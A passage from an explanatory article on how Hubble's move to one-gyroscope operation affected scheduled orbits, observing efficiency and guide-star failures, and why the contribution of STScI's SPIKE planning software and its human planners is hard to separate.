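| Crouse's forecast, June 2024 | 74 | 85 |
| Teplitz, December 2024 | More than 70 | 10 to 15 percent lower |
| Carlberg, May 2026 | About 81 | About 82 to 84 |
| STScI, 2026 | 83 | 84 |

The forecast was about right for the first six months, and then the schedule recovered most of the lost orbits. Hardware still limited Hubble to about half the sky at any one time, compared with 82 percent on three gyroscopes. The recovery must therefore have come largely from how people designed, planned and scheduled the observations, although none of these accounts shows how much each contributed.

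Like STScI, astronomers adapted to the new restrictions. They had written the programs accepted before June 2024 for a telescope with three gyroscopes, but those proposing for Cycle 33 already knew about the restrictions. STScI's *Reduced Gyro Mode Tips and Resources* warns that fixed roll angles and links between visits are the constraints most likely to leave a program with few or no scheduling opportunities. STScI's *Scheduling Efficiency and Visit Orbit Limits* recommends dividing long visits into smaller groups of orbits, because more than five orbits in a row are likely to be extremely hard to schedule.

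STScI also changed a default that affects how long an observation can be. A target is visible for longer in some orbits than in others. Programs used to be sized for the best 30 percent of orbits, and by default they are now sized for the best 70 percent.

Suppose ten possible orbits offer 56, 55, 54, 53, 52, 51, 50, 48, 45 and 40 minutes. Under the old default, an observation could last 54 minutes but would fit into only three of the orbits. Under the new one, it is limited to 50 minutes and fits into seven. The weekly scheduler has more than twice as many orbits to choose from, and a count of scheduled orbits includes that benefit. The count leaves out the roughly 7 percent of observing time that the astronomer loses in the orbit used.

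The efficiency figures are consistent with a loss of this kind. STScI's status page gives 50 to 55 percent on one gyroscope and 53 to 58 percent on three. The midpoint of the range is about 5 percent lower on one gyroscope, while the number of orbits has fallen by only 1 percent. But the ranges overlap, and Watkins and Roman-Duval put the three-gyroscope range at 55 to 58 percent, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Reid (2025), in *How STScI Supports You*, gives about 55 percent for one-gyroscope mode and calls its performance significantly better than expected.

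A scheduled orbit produces data only if the observation succeeds. Carlberg reports that the guide-star failure rate is now 5 to 10 percent or more, up from a historical 2 to 4 percent, mainly because of problems with the fine guidance sensors. If 8 percent of 83 orbits fail, about 76 succeed, which is 6 percent fewer than the 81 or so that succeed when 3 percent of 84 fail. Planners can do little about a worn sensor, but starting in Cycle 34, STScI will try to limit the failures by using one guide star instead of two for many short exposures.

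None of these measures accounts for the science that Hubble can no longer do. According to Space Daily, a 2016 STScI study estimated that one-gyroscope operation would reduce overall scientific productivity by 20 to 25 percent, after accounting for the smaller area of sky and the restrictions on targets. That estimate predates the recovery in scheduled orbits, but a full schedule wouldn't restore an observation that needs a part of the sky Hubble can't reach on the right date.

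### Why the credit is hard to divide

SPIKE affects the efficiency of a weekly schedule only through the pool of observations it provides to the weekly schedulers. High efficiency in a given week could result from a well-balanced plan, a skilled scheduler or an unusually convenient set of targets, so the efficiency figure alone is not enough to identify the cause.

There is also no suitable period without SPIKE for comparison, because STScI began using it in Hubble's first year in orbit. By the time Giuliano reported efficiencies of over 50 percent, astronauts had corrected the effects of the faulty mirror, STScI had introduced plan windows, and astronomers had begun to receive their time in whole orbits and to check their programs with RPS2. Guide-star acquisition had also become faster. Any of these changes could have helped fill the schedule.

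Other telescopes don't provide a fair comparison either. STScI plans observations for both Hubble and Webb, and Reid reports that Webb spends 81 percent of its time on its targets. But Webb is far from the Earth, which never interrupts its observations as it does Hubble's, so Webb's higher figure is due more to its orbit than to its planners.

A convincing test would compare two plans built from the same Hubble observations and spacecraft constraints. Staff could build one plan with SPIKE alone, have planners revise a copy, and give both to the weekly schedulers without saying which one the planners had revised. The trial plan for two-gyroscope operation came close to this design, but it varied the number of gyroscopes, not the planning method. Johnston's comparison for the EUVE satellite varied the method, but between two automated searches, so it doesn't show what planners add. Neither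 Giuliano nor Adler reports a test of this kind for Hubble.

In Astronomy's *James Webb, Hubble space telescopes face reduction in operations over funding shortfalls*, Reid warned that possible budget cuts could make Webb "much less efficient" by leaving fewer people to work on its scheduling. Such cuts would be a crude experiment, but if STScI lost schedulers while the software and the telescope stayed the same, a fall in efficiency would be some of the first direct evidence of how much their work contributes.
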